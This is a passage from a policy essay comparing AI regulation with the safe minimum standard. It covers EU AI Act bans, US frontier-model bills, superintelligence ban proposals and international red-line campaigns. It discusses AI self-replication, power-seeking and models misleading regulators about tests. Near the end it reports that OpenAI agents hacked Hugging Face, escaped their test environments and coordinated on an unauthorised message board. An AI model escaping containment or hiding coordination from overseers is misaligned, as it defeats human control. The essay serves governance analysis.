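- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
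- using biometric data to infer someone's race, religion, politics, union membership or sexual orientation;
- identifying people at a distance in real time, in public places, for law enforcement.

Legislators added two more prohibited practices to the EU AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes them as bans on sexual deepfakes and on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide, puts the maximum fine for any of the ten prohibited practices at €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

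None of these bans has a general exception for cost, even cost to the whole economy. But most have limits in their definitions. Manipulation is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Police may not predict crimes from a profile alone, but they may use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. Employers may infer workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons.

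Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* explains that the ban on sexual deepfakes covers systems whose provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". The law's recitals mention filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking prompts and outputs. Almost any capable image generator could produce a sexual deepfake if a user found the right prompt. A model may keep that ability if its safeguards are good enough, much as a developer's threshold for residual risk allows a model to keep a dangerous capability. Under the ban, however, regulators and courts ultimately decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

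### When police may scan faces

The most detailed exception concerns real-time remote biometric identification, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Suppose a girl has been abducted, and a witness last saw her at a railway station. The police want to scan everyone who passes through for the next six hours.

They first need a national law that permits this, because the AI Act leaves it to member states to decide whether to authorise such scans. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts, make the same point. In a country without such a law, the ban applies even to a search for an abducted child.

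The scan must also be strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack;
3. locating or identifying a suspect in a serious crime listed in an annex, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the country's maximum penalty for it is at least four years in prison.

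The police may scan for the girl under the first purpose. Shoplifting is not on the list, so they may not scan for a shoplifter, however much the shops have lost.

Next, the police must consider how serious, probable and extensive the harm would be if they did not use the system. They must consider the same three things about the consequences of using it for the rights of everyone affected. Here, a child's life is at stake, but the cameras may scan 50,000 travellers and wrongly match a few of them. The Act requires limits that reduce the intrusion, such as searching only for the girl and her suspected abductor, only at that station and only for those six hours.

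The police must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. They then apply to a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding. The court or authority may approve the scan only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the scan is necessary and proportionate.

In an urgent case, the police can start scanning at once but must apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. Even with approval, they may not use a match alone as the basis for a decision that harms someone's legal position.

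This part of Article 5 is the closest to the cost exception in the safe minimum standard (SMS). The scan is forbidden by default, the burden of proof is on the police, and someone outside the police decides. The police must also say what society would lose if the ban were kept. The procedure is much quicker than an application to the Endangered Species Committee.

The bar is probably lower than Bishop's, though, because the authority asks whether a scan is proportionate, not whether doing without it would be intolerable. The list of purposes excludes minor crimes, but the authority weighs each request for a listed purpose case by case. Busy courts might come to approve such requests routinely, and the decision process would then hardly be extraordinary.

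The procedure does not cover police searches of recorded footage, which come under less strict rules than searches of live video. The Act does not apply at all to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. American endangered-species law also has a national security exemption, but it applies only if the Secretary of Defense makes a finding.

### Rights and irreversible loss

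The Act's recitals justify the bans on the ground that these practices conflict with human dignity, equality, privacy and other fundamental rights. Violating a right is wrong even if the violation can later be remedied. For example, an employer that has unlawfully monitored its workers' emotions can switch off the system, delete the records and pay compensation, so society has not permanently lost anything.

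Some of the harm is permanent for the victim. A fake sexual image may circulate for the rest of someone's life, and nobody can be sure they have deleted every copy of a database of faces. A government that could identify everyone on every street might also become impossible to remove, much like Bostrom's example of a stable regime that rules through surveillance. But the ban on real-time scanning applies from the first scan at a single station, and nobody has to show that the scan makes such a regime more likely.

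Article 5 therefore fails the first of the five questions about the SMS, whether the feared loss is irreversible past an uncertain line. This affects the second question too. A fishery authority can allow fishing while the stock is safely above 40,000 tonnes, but no comparable amount of social scoring is harmless, so legislators had no reason to look for a threshold and add a margin for error.

Article 5 permits a scan for three purposes, each of which protects people from violence or serious crime, so one person's rights give way to another's. Money alone is never a sufficient reason, whereas under the safe minimum standard lost income and jobs count towards the social cost that can override the limit. Article 5 is therefore a poor precedent for arguing that a legal limit on catastrophic risk should yield to economic loss.

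### The European duty not to proceed

The AI Act has separate rules for severe risks from frontier models, but no list of banned models. Providers must assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

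The safety chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

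The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If it considers the risk unacceptable once a model can plan 50 per cent of the steps in making a weapon, and its test may be wrong by 10 percentage points, it should treat a score of 40 per cent as the limit. The voluntary commitments made at Seoul do not require such a margin. The Code therefore does better than those commitments on the second question about the SMS, which is whether the limit lies short of the point of no return.

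A signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, it must reduce them before continuing. Depending on the case, it may have to add safeguards and reassess the model, restrict access, or withdraw the model from the market.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet European and Californian law. The framework applies the same rule to deployment and has no equivalent of the competitor clause, but OpenAI still decides which risks are acceptable.

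The main difference from a voluntary framework is that the Commission can disagree with the provider's judgement. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model itself and fine a provider that ignores its requests. It can ask the provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate.

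The burden of proof is therefore divided. The developer has to justify going ahead, but the Commission needs its own evidence to overrule the developer. An inconclusive evaluation might not be enough, in which case the developer's judgement would stand.

Neither the Code nor the Act sets a level of cost at which a dangerous model may stay on the market. Cost can still matter under the words "necessary and appropriate", since EU law generally requires public authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that works. That rule governs the choice of measure, and it would become a cost exception only if the Commission left an unacceptable risk in place because every effective remedy was too expensive.

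The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is less than half the maximum for the practices banned by Article 5. A company could face a larger fine for monitoring its workers' emotions than for failing to contain a model that might escape human control.

### Published limits in California and New York

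California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives legal force to previously voluntary promises, but the statute doesn't set a maximum level of risk or let the state stop a model. A developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

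An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The ban would have stopped large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version no longer contains the ban. From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York will have to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

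CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states up to June 2026. The strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law.

A court applying the ban that New York dropped might have accepted considerable danger from a very useful model. Under American liability law, whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on the activity's value and how much it would have cost to make it safer. The court, rather than the developer, would still have had the final say.

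The surviving laws also leave out some large harms. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both laws define catastrophic risk by the harm from a "single incident". If a model helped 100 criminals each kill ten people in separate attacks, no attack would reach California's threshold of more than 50 deaths, although 1,000 people would have died.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of an earlier, broader draft. It calls the bill mainly a "visibility bill", though one with "a big stick attached". Most of the bill deals with published frameworks, audits and incident reports.

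The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. The safe minimum standard was meant to replace this kind of case-by-case weighing when an irreversible loss is near.

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $60 billion but has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the mitigation is acceptable under the FRONTIER Act's definition. It would remain acceptable even if another $100 million of safeguards could cut the chance to 1 per cent and the expected loss by $40 billion. British safety regulators would require those safeguards because they cost so little compared with the reduction in risk. The Endangered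 Species Committee must also ask whether a reasonable alternative exists. The Act's definition includes neither test.

The result also depends on how assessors value a permanent loss. If they use Bostrom's estimates of how many future lives are at stake, almost no benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of extinction, and the definition would work much like maxipok. If they count only people alive today, the definition becomes far more lenient. It does not specify how to value such a loss or who has to receive the benefits, so a developer's profits might count as much as a cure for a disease.

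The bill distinguishes developers by size. A large developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a framework that identifies its risk thresholds, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it complies. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also needs a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess whether its safeguards meet the test of benefits against risk.

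Verifiers have some reason to be strict. A verifier must prove that it is independent of the AI industry, and the government must revoke its licence if models it has verified fall short. It can keep the licence if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer failed to act. The penalty works best for failures that people discover and survive, because the threat of losing a licence after a permanent catastrophe is a weak deterrent.

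Several parts of the definition of catastrophic risk are relevant to the exceptions that developers have written for themselves. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", which leaves out the surprises that Bishop and Scott call nescience. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Information also does not count if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a limited version of the argument from marginal risk. A developer can point to a textbook with the same instructions, but the exclusion does not cover instructions available only from a rival's model. Another clause makes this less clear, because help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". A developer might argue that a rival's freely downloadable model has made the help public.

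The bill covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Officials must review this figure at least every two years, taking into account progress in algorithms and hardware, but they may only raise it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### Emergency orders

According to BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to establish the danger before it could stop the model, and that may be too late, since people may not know that a catastrophe is imminent until it is hard to prevent.

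The wording of the bill may allow earlier action. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster may be years away. The Secretary could then stop a model as soon as its owner had built it and could not control it. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

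Anthropic's own proposal would make it harder to stop a model. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the evidence were inconclusive, the developer could go ahead.

OpenAI's voluntary rule was stricter on this point, since the company paused some work on Astra merely because it could not rule out the Critical level. A government would probably lose in court if it argued only that nobody could rule out a danger.

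One good reason to involve a court, however, is that an official with the power to stop a model could use it to punish a company for political reasons or to help a competitor. The Gulf of Mexico exemption shows how much a single official's finding can decide when the law requires no hearing and no evidence. A statute could let the Secretary stop a model at once and require a court to confirm the order within a few days. European police already follow a comparable rule when they start an urgent scan and apply for authorisation afterwards, although the scan crosses a limit, whereas the Secretary's order would enforce one.

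### Approval before release

The strongest American bills would put more of the burden on developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

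Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Independent verifiers would test the models. If their tests were inconclusive, the developer would probably have to wait, because it would not yet have approval.

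The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use matters for loss of control because a model that can escape is dangerous even before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

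In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs describes a separate emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The bill would thus set an ordinary standard that developers must meet before deployment and an emergency standard for government intervention if a danger appears suddenly.

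The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI improves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the computing power and other inputs they use. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

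Of the American proposals, this one comes closest to the safe practices that Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred to a single number. If nobody knows at what level of ability a model could escape human control, a limit on speed at least gives researchers time to notice warning signs between one model and the next. But it does not keep developers out of the zone permanently unless someone also decides where they must stop.

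The word "unacceptably" also lets the Secretary consider what society would lose if a model were blocked. That could work like Bishop's proviso or turn into ordinary cost-benefit analysis, depending on how large the loss would have to be to justify allowing the model. A decision by the Secretary alone also falls short of the searching public procedure that Randall and Farmer wanted.

| Proposal | Who must show what | When the government could stop a model |
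|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Very large developers must satisfy a licensed verifier that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | When the Secretary of Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval before release | When the developer has no approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer's models must meet government standards | When the Secretary considers a model unacceptably dangerous, or in an emergency |
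| Anthropic's draft | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | When the court is persuaded |

None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three newer bills with a sponsor from each party. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws.

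Bills not passed before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. If the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would not apply for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

### A ban on superintelligence

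Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 23 September 2026, would go further than any of these bills. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently outlaw AI far more capable than people and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The burden of proof hardly matters under such a ban, because a developer could not get permission by showing that its superintelligent system was safe.

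The bill would also prohibit systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause the development of advanced AI. Prohibiting precursors sets the limit short of the feared threshold, as the SMS requires, but it also means that society gives up benefits sooner. An article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), objects that the ban would cover systems people already use. If that is right, the losses would begin immediately, and legislators would have to consider whether they were tolerable.

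"Permanent" means less in a statute than in Bostrom's account of stagnation. Congress can repeal any law, so the ban would be permanent in his sense only if enforcing it gave someone the power to prevent repeal, or if people lost the ability to develop the technology. If the text contains no exception, only a vote in Congress can relax the ban. Congress used such a vote to exempt Tellico Dam.

The ban has little chance of passing soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators did not expect it to move and had no timetable for rival bills from Senators John Kennedy and Josh Hawley. An American ban would leave developers in other countries free to continue, so its supporters would need an international agreement to make it effective.

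## International calls for AI red lines

In the autumn of 2025, two campaigns called for prohibitions on AI that would go well beyond any existing law. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses of AI and which AI behaviours to prohibit entirely. The Statement on Superintelligence, published a month later, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

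### The Global Call and its examples

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised it, according to the launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and the totals have since passed 300 people and 90 organisations.

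Some signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jason Clinton of Anthropic, work for companies that the red lines would restrict. Z.ai, the Chinese developer that made the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, has also signed.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its organisers say that national governments would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check that systems from any country comply.

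The Global Call does not fix the lines themselves. Its organisers leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats and endorse no particular prohibition, but they offer examples of two kinds. Bans on uses would stop people from:

- letting AI make the decision to launch nuclear weapons;
- killing people with weapons that no human meaningfully controls;
- running mass surveillance or social scoring;
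- passing off an AI system as a human;
- generating child sexual abuse material;
- manipulating large populations with persuasion beyond the skill of human experts.

Bans on behaviours would cover AI systems that:

- can disrupt critical infrastructure, if their release is uncontrolled;
- help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation;
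- cannot be shut down at once if people lose control of them.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website that supports the campaign, uses surveillance to explain the difference between banning a use of AI and banning a behaviour. A ban on the use forbids a city to run AI on its street cameras, even though the software could do the job. A ban on the behaviour requires a system that will not track its owner's neighbours even when the owner asks it to. Use bans bind users and are mostly enforced after a violation, while behaviour bans bind developers, who would have to prove compliance before release.

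Most existing law regulates how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the jurisdictions it covers take this approach, while the international debate is largely about capabilities. Negotiators can therefore borrow wording for a ban on a use such as social scoring more easily than for a ban on a capability such as self-replication.

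The organisers' account of behavioural lines also leaves open whether a red line forbids a dangerous ability altogether or only when it lacks safeguards. They cite OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and describe this as a red line that a company has already put into practice. But OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, because it considered the safeguards sufficient. Governments would have to decide which kind of red line to adopt. If they forbid only abilities without safeguards, they will have adopted something close to a developer's threshold, though with an outside judge of whether the safeguards are sufficient.

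### The Beijing list

Scientists had drawn up a list of behavioural red lines 18 months earlier, two months before the Seoul summit. They did so in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western experts. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the list had 24 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

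Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
4. autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
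5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things.

The fifth red line protects the other four, because a regulator can't enforce them if a system can fake its test results. The Global Call's examples include no equivalent.

The Beijing signatories made developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also proposed that countries should lose access to global markets if an international audit found their regulations too weak. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, specifies that developers must show the authorities of their own country that their systems will not cross the lines.

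### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published the Statement on 22 October 2025 (date confirmed by Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Statement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people had signed it, the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Signatories range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama.

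Hardin (2026) gives the full one-sentence text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The proposed prohibition would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. In a poll that FLI commissioned or ran alongside the launch, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

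The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply requires adequate safety measures. That description fits the first condition well but not the second, under which a system that every scientist considered safe would stay illegal if the public did not want it.

### When a ban ends, and when it yields

Suppose an authority closes a fishery because the stock has fallen to 40,000 tonnes. It may promise to reopen the fishery when the stock recovers to 60,000 tonnes, which is a condition for lifting the ban. Or it may let boats out while the stock is still low because the closure is ruining coastal communities. Only the second provision is a cost exception, because it accepts the danger to the stock in order to limit the harm from the closure.

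The Statement's only conditions for lifting the ban are scientific consensus that superintelligence is controllable and public support. The number of diseases superintelligence might cure and the time people have waited for those cures have no bearing on the first condition. They could affect the second, because voters may want the cures. But both conditions have to be met, so even overwhelming public demand could not make up for a lack of scientific consensus. The conditions are also only a minimum, because the Statement does not oblige governments to lift the ban once both are met.

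A ban that later generations can lift avoids the permanent stagnation that Bostrom fears, but if the conditions for lifting it are impossible to meet, the ban is permanent in practice. The signatories do not say how many scientists make a broad consensus or who would count them. It may also be difficult to gather convincing evidence about superintelligence without building something close to it.

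*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a more detailed proposal with a similar end condition: the agreement would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. It also exempts safe AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. This exemption makes the ban less burdensome by narrowing it, but it doesn't permit dangerous development on the grounds that abstaining has become too burdensome.

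### The two campaigns and the safe minimum standard

Both campaigns warn of permanent losses. The Global Call's organisers say red lines are meant above all to prevent severe and "potentially irreversible" harms, and FLI names human extinction among the dangers of superintelligence. A system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers might also be impossible to recall. But some of the Global Call's examples, such as chatbots that pose as humans, are problems an owner can correct. Like most of the bans in the EU's AI Act, these red lines protect rights whether or not the damage is permanent.

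Most of the behavioural red lines prohibit conduct that falls short of catastrophe. An AI system that copies itself once without permission has probably done little damage, just as a fish stock of 40,000 tonnes has not collapsed. The margin of safety is smaller for weapons of mass destruction, because the organisers' example forbids only deploying the AI system. A developer could still build it, and a thief could steal its weights.

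The Statement leaves hardly any safety margin. A company could keep training more capable systems until one outperformed all humans at most cognitive tasks, and it could not be sure beforehand which training run would produce that system. A model might also escape human control well before reaching that level. Lawmakers who wanted to carry out the Statement would need an earlier line, such as the "precursor" traits in Senator Sanders's bill or the restrictions on research in the draft agreement.

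In both cases the prohibition is the default, and people who want to cross the line bear the burden of proof. The OECD article says developers who cannot show that their systems comply "must go back to the drawing board". Under the Statement, most of the scientific community would also have to find the developer's evidence convincing.

Neither campaign's proposal includes the exception for high costs that Bishop added to the safe minimum standard (SMS). The Global Call's organisers define red lines as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances", which is close to Ciriacy-Wantrup's "under all conditions". Ciriacy-Wantrup could leave out such an exception because he expected protection to cost little, and the campaigners seem to make the same assumption. The Global Call's organisers expect safe innovation to continue, and FLI argues that controllable AI tools can provide the benefits in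 health, energy and education. Their texts contain no guidance for governments on what to do if the costs are higher than expected.

### "Universally unacceptable"

The Global Call addresses "universally unacceptable risks". Nearly everyone would find an engineered pandemic unacceptable, but people may still disagree about whether a government should accept a one in 10,000 chance that a useful model will contribute to one. British safety regulators dealt with this problem by attaching numbers to the word "intolerable". The Global Call's organisers do not need numbers for a red line that forbids specific conduct, such as handing a launch decision to a machine, but they do need them for one that depends on how likely a system is to misbehave.

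The word "universally" also implies agreement. The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". This is a practical way to negotiate a treaty, but it favours lines that few governments object to, which may not be the ones that prevent the worst losses.

Support for the proposed red lines is uneven. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, whereas it is scientists from both countries who back the red line on self-replication. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that mass surveillance is not among the six dangers on which the campaign's own workshops converged.

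### Exceptions in earlier bans

The campaigners cite earlier international agreements as evidence that governments can set such limits. Most of these agreements contain exceptions.

| Agreement | What it restricts | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Production and consumption of substances that deplete the ozone layer | Uses that the member states jointly accept as essential |
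| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons | Work with dangerous agents for peaceful or protective purposes, such as vaccines |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | Developing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Toxic chemicals for industry, medicine, research, protection and riot control by police |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning (2005) | Human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity | Anything a state chooses to permit, since the declaration is not binding |

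States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never to use such weapons "under any circumstances", a phrase the Global Call's organisers also use. The convention's exceptions depend on purpose. A state may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection, but no economic loss would entitle it to make weapons from them. A red line against AI that helps people make biological weapons would need a similar exception for vaccine researchers, who ask some of the same questions as an attacker.

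Both weapons conventions also let a state withdraw with about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state alone makes that judgement, much as the US Secretary of Defense alone decides that national security requires an exemption from the Endangered Species Act. Governments do use such clauses. In 2025, fear of Russia led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to announce that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which the campaign also cites as a precedent.

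The cloning declaration is a weak model. The General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and continued to allow researchers to clone embryos.

Only the Montreal Protocol has anything like the cost exception in the SMS. In 1992 its members agreed that a use is essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no acceptable alternative that is technically and economically feasible. A government nominated the use, an expert panel assessed it, and the members jointly decided whether to exempt it. They exempted asthma inhalers, for example, until manufacturers could replace the propellant. For the pesticide methyl bromide, they later allowed uses whose loss would cause "significant market disruption", a much lower bar than an intolerable cost to society.

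This procedure is closer than most to Randall and Farmer's extraordinary decision process, but it suits ozone better than AI. The gas in a few million inhalers does small, roughly predictable damage, so members could permit it and still protect the ozone layer. But a single exemption for a self-replicating AI system might cause the entire loss that the red line is meant to prevent. Exemptions of this kind would make more sense for red lines where each violation adds limited harm.

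### Objections and replies

Many AI researchers doubt that anyone can define red lines. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines for automated AI research, and even supporters saw difficulties. "Autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, and a broad definition might cover routine work such as making a program run faster. Jackson and colleagues also find that existing definitions of thresholds and red lines are largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

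The OECD article replies that regulators can mark out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrow the grey area between them case by case. It suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This definition would also cover an agent that buys computing time on its user's instructions, so a large grey area would remain. Self-replication is easier to define because it consists of identifiable acts. But a company could still comply with the organisers' wording while authorising a month of automated self-improvement with one signature.

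Proving compliance may be harder still. The same article concedes that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems would stay within a red line. The models' workings are opaque, they learn by imitating people, and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. The article defends the requirement by comparison with nuclear power, where an operator must prove that a plant is safe before starting it, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that safe. This position is consistent, but a strict behavioural line with this burden of proof could take today's leading models off the market, which is hard to reconcile with the campaign's assurance that safe innovation would continue.

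Governments would also have to verify each other's compliance. One employee of a leading AI company, interviewed about red lines, expected verification to be "a nightmare". *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) categorises the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed AI agreements, including satellite surveillance in visible and infrared light. Satellites may find a large data centre, but they can't show what researchers are working on, so *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might monitor prohibited research.

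The draft agreement on superintelligence acknowledges that it is hard to predict how well its measures would work. It proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control often has, and adding restrictions later. A treaty can also be useful without good verification. One example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, although the Soviet Union exploited this to run a large secret weapons programme after joining.

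Rivalry between states is probably the most serious obstacle to international red lines, because a government may refuse a limit that it thinks its rivals will ignore. The Global Call's organisers answer that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that smaller countries banned landmines without the largest military powers. The landmine precedent is less helpful for AI, because a country that gives up mines protects its own civilians whatever others do, but banning dangerous AI at home can't protect them from a system that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory.

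Smaller countries have some leverage as customers. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, has urged every country to exclude companies that do not meet basic safety requirements. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) also calls for licences before development and a halt to AI that improves itself. Market access would matter to a company that sells worldwide, but much less to a military programme.

The last common objection, which one of the interviewed researchers raised, is that lines drawn too early would hold back useful technology. Another researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A rule without exceptions forbids even crossings that would do more good than harm, but it also prevents companies and ministers from negotiating exceptions. That reliability is worth less if the lost benefits are large.

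### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United Nations has created two bodies that could help to define red lines. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In September the panel described how the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Aguirre quotes its warning that current safeguards are "unravelling". The panel has evidence of behaviour close to what the campaigners want to forbid, but its findings do not oblige any government to act.

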